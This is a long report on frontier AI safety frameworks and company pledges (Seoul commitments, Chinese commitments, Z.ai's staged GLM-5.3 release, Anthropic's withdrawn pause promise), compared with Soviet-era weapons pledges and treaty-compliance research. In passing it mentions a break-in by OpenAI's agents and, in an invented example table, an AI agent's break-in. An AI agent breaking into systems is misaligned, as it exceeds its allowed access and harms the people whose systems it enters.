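A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when a model crosses a risk threshold. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, each firm had to set thresholds, explain how it had chosen them, give specific examples of situations that would cross them, and promise to stop if it could not keep risks below them. The thresholds were supposed to be definite enough for someone to assess whether a model had breached them. If a model reached one, the firm would continue only if it judged that its safeguards kept the remaining risk below the threshold.

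It is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it has kept its promise to stop, because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A firm that never holds back a model may have safe models, high thresholds or poor tests. The pledge also contains no penalties, so a firm that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment.

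### Who has published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks early. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that thirteen other companies had signalled that they would publish theirs by February 2025. Seven of the thirteen had done so by December 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Several published in the days before the Paris summit, which is fairly good evidence that the deadline had some effect. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August.

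Four more companies joined the pledge after Seoul, and two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, published frameworks. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research group that tests advanced models. Six signatories had published nothing: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI in China, Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

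IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the firms that have published policies, notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework is for AI that runs on devices. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so a firm well behind the leaders could argue that it has nothing to write about, though it is then hard to see why it signed.

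METR also found that nine of the twelve documents set out capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all three. On a strict reading, then, ten months after the deadline six of the twenty signatories had delivered the framework they promised.

G42 is on that short list despite its ties to the state. The Abu Dhabi company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42's framework covers help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and one of its warning signs is a model that could help someone with only introductory biology develop a biological weapon. The framework does not list loss of control among the capabilities G42 will monitor. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs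 to the Abu Dhabi government and develops the Falcon models, signed the same pledge on the same day but published no framework.

### China's signatories

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from state investment funds. It was the only Chinese firm to sign the commitments in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

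According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Z.ai still had "no published framework" in June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for the index. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. An earlier table from the institute had listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. Some of the table's entries came from a survey of the companies, so Z.ai itself may have supplied this one. METR looked for the documents themselves for its December count and did not find one from Z.ai.

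The index doesn't grade MiniMax or 01.AI. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese companies' safety work closely, ran no headline between May and October 2026 about a framework from any of the three. This is further, though weak, evidence that none of them has published one.

Z.ai may have told its own government more than it has told the public. Since 2023 companies have had to submit a security assessment to China's internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public, and outsiders seldom see these assessments. The Seoul text let firms share sensitive details only with their governments, but it required them to publish the framework itself. Z.ai therefore broke its promise to publish one, even if its internal safety practices are careful. But the Future of Life Institute called it more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it answered the institute's survey, unlike Alibaba, DeepSeek,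 Mistral and xAI.

Z.ai had also signed a domestic pledge. It was one of seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, that signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) in December 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that takes guidance from the industry ministry, organised the commitments, and the ministry's think tank, CAICT, announced them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that their wording was similar, and sometimes identical, to that of the Seoul text. The signatories promise to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find severe threats, and to be open about what the models can and cannot do.

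The Chinese text is more thorough than the Seoul one on securing data and infrastructure, and it has a line on safeguards for open-source projects. But it does not require signatories to name a level of risk they would refuse to accept, or to promise to stop if they reach it. Singer suggests that Beijing did not want to appear to be overregulating AI after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies. Without such a requirement, the pledge is very hard to break. A company could spend a week on red-teaming, publish a page on its model's limitations and say that it had complied.

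The Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, reissued the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign this time. Outsiders can learn more from a refusal than from a signature, as they did when Washington refused to sign in Paris, but DeepSeek keeps a low public profile and may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to safety. Thirteen companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

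AI Frontiers considers compliance with these pledges a key indicator of how much Chinese developers care about safety. But the pledges contain little that can be measured, so what a company does when it has a dangerous model is better evidence.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Meanwhile, the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

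The company's own figures support its concern. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting flaws, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within the longer time limit, up from 39 for its predecessor. Z.ai published these figures in *GLM-5.3*, the model card that accompanies the now-public weights. The card includes results on sixteen benchmarks, but none from the safety evaluation that justified the delay. Outsiders can see that Z.ai waited, but they can't learn from the card what the evaluation found or whether it changed anything.

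Z.ai's Seoul pledge includes testing models before release, so the delay counts in its favour, though how much is unclear. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance and has never published a threshold, so nobody can tell what result would have made it withhold the weights permanently. Waiting two weeks is also about as easy for a careless company as for a careful one. The delay may even benefit the company, because warning that a model is too dangerous to release yet advertises the model's capabilities.

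Z.ai also admitted that once the weights were public it could not control how people modified or used the model, so any safeguards it added in those two weeks were temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. But American firms also earn more by keeping their models closed, and open models have some safety benefits. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used Z.ai's previous model because the guardrails on American ones hindered the work.

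According to the model card, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained it on cyber tasks. Both may be true, since the largest gains came in exploiting flaws, a later step than finding them. But the Seoul signatories promised to monitor how close their models were to a threshold, and a company that did this well should not have been surprised.

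### Grading the frameworks

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to almost nothing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France. They used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Two researchers marked the frameworks and two others reviewed the marks. The paper includes the reasoning behind all 780 marks.

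The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most of the twelve could triple their scores by adopting practices that other companies already use.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, a central part of the Seoul promise. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks are vague about who could order a halt, and say that the company "may" pause or will do so "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that such documents are more useful to the companies than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

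The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, from benchmark results to whistleblowing policies, and averages the judgements of seven experts. The table shows both sets of marks for the firms most relevant here.

| Company | Pledge signed | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | 34% | C+ |
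| OpenAI | Seoul | 33% | C |
| G42 | Seoul | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Seoul | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul | 20% | C |
| xAI | Seoul | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | Seoul and Chinese | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | Seoul | No framework | F |
| Alibaba | Chinese | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | Chinese, 2024 only | No framework | F |

Among the lowest-scoring firms on the index, signing the Seoul pledge made little visible difference. On the index's underlying scale, which runs to 4.3, Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.88, and Alibaba, which did not, scored 0.87. Mistral had the lowest score of all, although it had signed.

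### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Stelling and colleagues' 34% score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had pioneered this kind of policy in September 2023, and a promise to pause was one of the policy's main attractions.

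The change can reasonably be defended, because if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the least careful firms set the pace. But that was as true in 2023 as in 2026, and a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping hurts the company. As the models became more valuable, firms had more to gain from breaking the promise, while the penalty was still a few weeks of bad press.

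The Seoul text allows firms to change their "approaches" to meeting the commitments if they explain their reasons in public, and Anthropic did make its change openly. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't contain has no exception for a company with a rival close behind, so a firm that adds one changes the commitment itself rather than its approach to meeting it.

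The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. With Anthropic, that makes four of the six firms whose frameworks had fully met the Seoul terms. The institute's index does not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The offer will not restrain any firm until governments or companies build a system for such a joint, verifiable pause.

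Still, withdrawing a promise in public is more honest than leaving it on the website and ignoring it, as a company that meant to deceive would have done. This perhaps makes Anthropic's remaining commitments slightly more believable, and other firms' unconditional promises to pause slightly less. The law may also have encouraged Anthropic to be open about the change. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives lawyers a good reason to delete any promise the company might not keep.

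### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, and they accept that a company may do more or less than it publishes. They give xAI as an example of a company that did less. It promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. Its draft framework had contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber skills. The final version, published the following month, no longer included them. Yet the earlier Future of Life Institute table listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", the same description as Anthropic's, based on the company's own survey answers.

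The scores also depend on the criteria used. SaferAI's criteria come from industries that have managed lethal risks for decades, and its researchers call them aspirational. Its top score was about a third. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, earlier compared companies with 42 recommended policies and found that none met more than 82% of best practices. Rankings differ too. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it looked at research and model cards as well as frameworks. A framework can also score well for having a threshold even if the company set it too high to flag any risk.

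Six of the seven experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute work in North America or Britain, and the seventh, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with campaigners as much as safe conduct. Chinese firms may also answer to regulators in ways that readers of English-language websites will miss. The institute tried to correct for this by briefing its panel on Chinese rules. The panel gave some credit for them and concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own initiative.

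Western bias doesn't explain the main result, though, because whether a framework is public is a matter of fact, and the index gave failing grades to an American, a Chinese and a European firm. The scores are most useful for comparing a company's promises with its own earlier ones. They are least useful for judging how safe its laboratory is, because a firm with a careful but secretive team would do badly on all of them. To judge safety, outsiders need to test the models themselves.

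### Can a company's pledge reveal its government's intentions?

Abu Dhabi's government backs both G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, but only G42 published a framework. If the pledges had expressed the government's will, it could easily have made the institute publish one too. G42's business interests more likely explain the difference. It depends on American chips and has Microsoft as an investor, so it has good reason to reassure Washington. Its framework may be sincere, but it is better evidence of what G42 needs from the United States than of Emirati policy. SaferAI also helped write the framework, as the paper by Stelling and colleagues discloses, which may help explain why it placed third on SaferAI's own criteria.

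Company pledges in China are more likely to have the state behind them, because a ministry-backed alliance gathered the signatures. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the commitments weight. He notes that in 2019 and 2020 working groups of the same alliance drew up recommendations and a joint industry pledge, which became a foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese industry pledge can therefore be an early step toward law. State media also treat the companies' promises as a national achievement. China Daily reported that an international safety report had highlighted the seventeen firms' commitments alongside the government's own AI safety framework.

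But the Chinese state has not visibly enforced any of this. DeepSeek skipped the second round and went on releasing models, with no public sign of a penalty. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 that officials did not regard it as an unacceptable risk. Similarly, Beijing could probably have got Z.ai to publish its missing framework easily, so its absence suggests that officials did not care much whether a Chinese firm kept a promise arranged by the British and South Korean governments. They may care more about promises made to their own ministry, but those are too loose for outsiders to tell.

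American firms' promises are also a poor guide to what Washington will do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security. No one could have predicted the refusal or the order from the Seoul text, in which Anthropic had promised to decide such matters by its own thresholds.

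Under the Seoul terms, companies had to explain how governments were involved, if at all, in assessing their models. A framework from Z.ai would have shown outsiders whether Beijing had any part in deciding what was too dangerous to release. The next useful evidence from China would be a binding rule that grew out of the 2024 commitments, as the deepfake rules grew out of the earlier pledge. A rule based on the clause on open-source safeguards would be the most revealing, because to enforce it regulators would have to tell companies like Z.ai when they may not publish their weights.

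## What does the record of earlier pledges on weapons and rights show?

Governments made their first AI pledges only a few years ago, and the archives on them are still closed. Pledges on weapons and human rights go back much further, and defectors, inspectors and archivists have since uncovered what governments actually did about some of them. The best-documented cases come from the Soviet Union, which lied about some of its promises and kept others that many in the West had doubted.

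### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, the day it opened for signature. The Convention took effect in March 1975 and forbids states to develop or produce biological weapons. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that for two decades it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. But it did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, so a state that planned to cheat could sign as easily as one that planned to comply.

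After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Moscow expanded its biological weapons work. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a commercial organisation. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, recalls in *Biohazard* that it had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Several thousand scientists and technicians worked there on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

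Much of the Soviet state took part in the biological weapons programme. Alibek lists the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences, the Party's Central Committee and the KGB. A small directorate of the General Staff ran the military side, and the Military-Industrial Commission oversaw the whole programme. Many of the scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Washington, meanwhile, underestimated how far the Soviet Union was breaking its promise.

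The first public clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year but had no right to inspect the site.

People who had worked inside the programme revealed the secret. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he showed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. George Bush, Margaret Thatcher and later John Major then challenged Mikhail Gorbachev about it, as Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001) recounts. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes.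 Their hosts had had time to clean up, but the visitors still saw equipment that was hard to explain as vaccine research.

Alibek joined the return visit to American sites that December and came away convinced that the United States had no such programme. He defected in 1992. Boris Yeltsin, who had by then replaced Gorbachev, reaffirmed Russia's commitment to the Convention on 29 January 1992. According to another Federation of American Scientists page, he also told Western leaders about the Soviet programmes and issued a decree banning them. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the programme's main historians, judge that officials did not obey the decree. The openness was brief, and foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

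Inside witnesses can be right that a programme existed and still leave a misleading impression of what it could do. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Alibek said in 1998 that the plan had been to load hundreds of tons of anthrax, along with some smallpox and plague, onto intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested a system for spreading germs from its SS-18 missile. Both accounts may be true, since Alibek was describing a plan, but newspaper readers in 1998 could easily have thought the warheads were ready. In 900 pages, the two historians could not establish why Moscow wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

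### The promise not to use nuclear weapons first

On 15 June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read the UN General Assembly a message from Leonid Brezhnev. It promised that the Soviet Union, with immediate effect, would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. NATO declined to match the promise because it relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, whose conventional forces were larger. The promise therefore suited Moscow whether or not it was sincere, since the Pact had the advantage in a war without nuclear weapons. Nobody could test the promise unless such a war broke out.

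When Germany reunified in 1990, its Defence Ministry acquired about 25,000 sealed documents from the East German army, which had destroyed many others. The ministry's analysts concluded that the Warsaw Pact had trained for a rapid attack deep into France (Cold War International History Project (1992)). In the Soyuz-83 exercise, held the year after Brezhnev promised not to use nuclear weapons first, troops were to reach the French frontier within 15 days and the Spanish border within 35. In a 1980 exercise, the Soviet and East German forces at the front had about 840 tactical nuclear weapons. In many exercises, commanders rehearsed firing such weapons either in a surprise first strike or in response to one.

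The analysts found that for some time after 1981 the exercise papers contained no further plans for using nuclear weapons, until such plans reappeared in 1988. The gap begins at about the time of the promise, but it is weak evidence that the planners took the promise seriously, because the staff had orders to destroy the papers after each exercise. Soyuz-83 is the only exercise in its series for which the papers partly survived, and there the Pact's commander, Marshal Kulikov, told officers to take into account "the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction". The Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives* reports that in 1986 Poland's leader, General Jaruzelski, was still warning Gorbachev that nobody should expect to be sipping coffee in Paris five or six days into a nuclear war.

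Soviet planners usually assumed that NATO would attack first. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* describes a 1964 war plan from the Czech archives that opens with a NATO strike and has Soviet-led forces near Lyon within nine days. On paper, such a plan is compatible with a promise not to go first. The German analysts thought the assumption was for show, because the troops rarely practised defence.

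The Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first was weakest when it would have mattered most. American intelligence judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to pre-empt large-scale nuclear use by NATO or to avoid general defeat. According to the assessment, which the National Security Archive holds, the Warsaw Pact's theorists took only pre-emption seriously. But a leader who pre-empts an expected attack has still used nuclear weapons first, and he may be wrong that the enemy was about to attack.

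The promise therefore had no real substance, but nobody has shown that it was a deliberate lie. The East Germans learned nothing about real Soviet planning beyond the exercises, and their papers do not record how Moscow would have decided to use nuclear weapons. The German Defence Ministry also had an interest in the result, since its minister used the report's foreword to credit NATO with keeping the peace. Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

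The East German papers do prove a different kind of deception. The army's intelligence chiefs had accurate estimates of NATO's strength, but planners invented extra divisions until NATO appeared to have a six-to-one advantage on the road to Berlin. Only a few insiders knew. An ordinary East German officer who told a Western visitor about the threat from NATO would have been sincere but wrong, because his superiors had lied to him.

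### Gorbachev's cuts

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth, within two years. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Europe. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. He asked for nothing in return. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, stepped down the same day.

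Many in the West were unconvinced. Even after the cuts, the Warsaw Pact would have more tanks than NATO, and the incoming Bush administration spent months reviewing its policy before responding. But the withdrawals went ahead, with journalists invited to watch in Hungary the following spring, and Western governments gradually came to believe that Soviet aims had changed.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has applied the idea of costly signals to such gestures. In his model, a sincere government can find a gesture that reassures its rival and is not too risky to make, as long as trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020) found support for the model in laboratory experiments.

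Gorbachev's choice of units fits this account well. Forward tank divisions and river-crossing troops are more useful for invading West Germany than for defending Russia, so giving them up would have hurt an aggressor more than a government that only wanted to be safe. The cuts were also one of several concessions. The Soviet army finished leaving Afghanistan in February 1989, and later that year Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. An aggressor might have made one of these concessions as a trick, but is unlikely to have made them all.

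Gorbachev's cuts are weaker evidence of goodwill because the Soviet economy may no longer have been able to support such a large army, in which case he gave up what he was going to lose anyway. They are still some evidence, since a government that was short of money but hoped to dominate Europe could have cut spending elsewhere and kept its best divisions in Germany.

### Inspections under the INF Treaty

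Gorbachev had already accepted foreign inspectors at military sites, which Soviet leaders had resisted for decades. He and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Within three years of the treaty taking effect in June 1988, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings (2016). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States. It also gave up the Oka, one of its most advanced missiles (Savranskaya and Blanton, *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*). Soviet generals had objected that the Oka's range was too short for the treaty to cover it.

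Inspectors from each country checked the other's declared sites and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. For all thirteen years, inspectors could also live beside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and examine what left it. If the Soviet Union had planned to keep a hidden force, accepting these terms would have put it at serious risk of exposure.

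Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argue in *Trust or verification?* that Gorbachev's acceptance of inspection was itself an act of trust because it left his country vulnerable, although people often describe inspection as a substitute for trust. They say he had first come to see the United States as more trustworthy. If they are right, a government that deeply distrusts its rival will refuse the inspections that might reassure both.

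The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, and the inspectors living at the factory gate left. Russia later tested a cruise missile that Washington said had a banned range. The United States accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, while Moscow denied the violation throughout. A former American official describes following the dispute in the New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*. Gorbachev's sincerity in 1987 did not bind his successors.

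### Do states that sign treaties behave better?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often states keep their word, because people remember the spectacular lies and the surprising acts of good faith. Scholars have therefore compared large numbers of states, including both signatories and non-signatories of a treaty.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued that a high rate of compliance with treaties may only show that the promises were easy to keep. Other scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and tend to choose those that require little more than they would have done anyway. They relied on game theory and on cases from arms control, trade and environmental policy, not on a statistical sample.

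Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics in 166 countries over nearly forty years. For each, she estimated whether countries that had ratified the relevant treaty behaved better than their wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and previous record would predict. She found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practice. For most of the worldwide treaties she found no detectable difference, and any statistically significant difference was for the worse. Countries that had ratified the Genocide Convention, for example, had worse records than expected, though this result disappeared when she left out her controls for individual countries. Among fully democratic countries, however, ratification was associated with better practice.

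Hathaway suggests that governments can use a treaty to deflect criticism. If outsiders reward a government for ratifying and seldom check what happens next, it can get the reward without changing anything. She acknowledges that the worst offenders may be more eager to ratify, or that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result with different data. They used annual reports from the US State Department and Amnesty International to score 153 states from 1976 to 1999 on a five-point scale for murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They compared these scores with how many of six core UN treaties each state had ratified. States that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, even after allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past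 repression. When the treaties were tested separately, the link was statistically significant for five of the six. The link weakened and was no longer significant once they allowed for conditions that affected all countries in a given year. They also could not tell whether ratification had encouraged repression or whether states already getting worse had also ratified.

Repressive governments ratify human rights treaties at about the same rate as governments with good records, according to Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from ratification about whether a government is repressive. Iraq, one of their examples, had ratified five of six human rights treaties by 1994, the year in which Amnesty International described repression there as extreme and systematic.

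In the same data, though, states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations tended to have better human rights records. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that activists can hold a government to a promise it never meant to keep, which they call the "paradox of empty promises".

The pessimistic findings about human rights treaties may partly result from how states' conduct was measured. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over the years, so the same conduct earned a worse score later on. Since states also ratified more treaties over time, this would make ratification look harmful when it was not.

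### The dispute over Article VIII

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons (2000) studied up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997 and found that members that had accepted the obligation were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions than the others. She concluded that the promise constrained governments because investors would notice if they broke it.

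von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data and asked when the behaviour changed. She found that the improvement began about four years before countries signed, when the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In those four years they already behaved like countries that had signed. The IMF encouraged members to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so signing marked the end of the reform.

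Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The drug will look harmful if only the sick take it and effective if only the healthy do. She used a statistical method that allowed for unmeasured differences between countries, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the treaty itself had little effect.

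Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that are already willing and then make it harder for them, or their successors, to change course. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about the shape of the data. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, the treaty's effect remained. They attributed most of the disagreement to von Stein's choice of statistical model.

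The dispute is unresolved, but both sides accept that countries already inclined to comply are more likely to sign. A signatory's good behaviour should therefore be compared with its behaviour before signing. The AI pledges allow a rough version of this check. Three of the Seoul signatories had published safety frameworks before they signed, so those frameworks cannot be attributed to the pledge.

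### What carries over to AI

Weapons leave physical traces, so an inspector can measure a missile, count the launchers and check a lorry leaving a factory. AI safety practice is mostly procedure inside an organisation. To find out whether a laboratory keeps a promise to test its models, an outsider has to know who ran the tests, whether the results reached the person who approved the release, and whether that person could have refused. An outsider can find data centres and judge from them how much computing power a country has, but not how carefully the country uses it.

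Biological weapons are therefore a closer comparison to AI than missiles are. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, so a lot depends on what the people using it intend. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing trade secrets and its own biodefence work. AI companies and governments can make the same objection to inspections of their laboratories. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat suggest that the objection is only partly right, because experts who knew what to look for learned something even from a laboratory that had prepared for them.

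Gorbachev's kind of gesture is harder to make with software. Rebuilding a tank division takes years, and foreigners would see it happening. A government that deleted a dangerous model to reassure a rival could keep a copy, and the rival would know this was possible. The government could instead give up computer chips, which are physical and expensive, but they are useful for almost everything, so losing them would hurt a peaceful country about as much as an aggressive one.

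Like human rights promises, AI safety promises concern what a government allows within its own borders. Hathaway points out that states have little incentive to police human rights elsewhere, because a government that mistreats its own citizens does not directly harm other states. An AI accident could cross borders within hours, which gives foreign governments a much stronger reason to watch. But AI safety promises are harder to study than human rights promises, for which researchers had decades of annual reports covering more than 150 countries. Only a few countries have companies building frontier models, and nobody has published comparable reports on their conduct for long enough to support a similar study.

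## Is there evidence that states conceal or lie about AI safety?

Governments have held back information about AI safety, and in one recent case government emails show how. Lying about their safety practices would be more serious, but it is much harder to prove.

### Hiding and showing

The American scholars J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who studied cheating in war, politics and stage magic, divided deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false. Each has three methods. The AI examples in this table are invented:

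| Method | What the deceiver does | How a government might do it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Makes the real thing blend into its surroundings | Leaves a laboratory accident out of the published figures |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Makes the real thing look like something else | Records an AI agent's break-in as an ordinary software fault |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Confuses an observer who knows something is there | Buries one alarming test result in a thousand pages of harmless ones |
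| Mimicking (showing) | Copies the look of something real | Opens a safety institute that resembles foreign ones but has nobody to run tests |
| Inventing (showing) | Makes up something new | Publishes results from tests that nobody ran |
| Decoying (showing) | Draws attention elsewhere | Takes visitors to an exemplary laboratory while riskier work goes on at another site |

Bell and Whaley count hiding as a kind of deception, and so does the National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), which notes that people can deceive without explicitly lying. Separating denial, or withholding information, from deception is still useful here because denial takes less evidence to prove. An accuser can prove that a government withheld a test result by showing that the result existed and that officials kept it back, but proving a lie requires showing that officials said something false and knew it. A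 spokesman who calls a charge groundless has therefore lied only if he knows that the charge is true.

Selective publication is the most convenient way for a cautious government to mislead, because every sentence it publishes can be true. Several companies have disclosed, in varying detail, that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests their models. According to teiss' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, Anthropic said it had provided both public and unreleased models, while Microsoft did not specify which of its models were involved. In September 2025 the center published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. If an agency found similar faults in American and Chinese models but published only those in the Chinese models, its reports could be accurate and still mislead readers. This case is hypothetical, but outsiders can't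 rule it out if they don't know which models an agency has tested.

Innocent conduct can look like most of the methods in the table. An institute without testers may be new or short of money, and an accident may be missing from the figures because nobody reported it. Each claim below is therefore graded as proven if documents or admissions confirm it, disputed if the public evidence is contested or has another plausible reading, and unsupported if it rests on assertion or suspicion.

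### The Medicare portal

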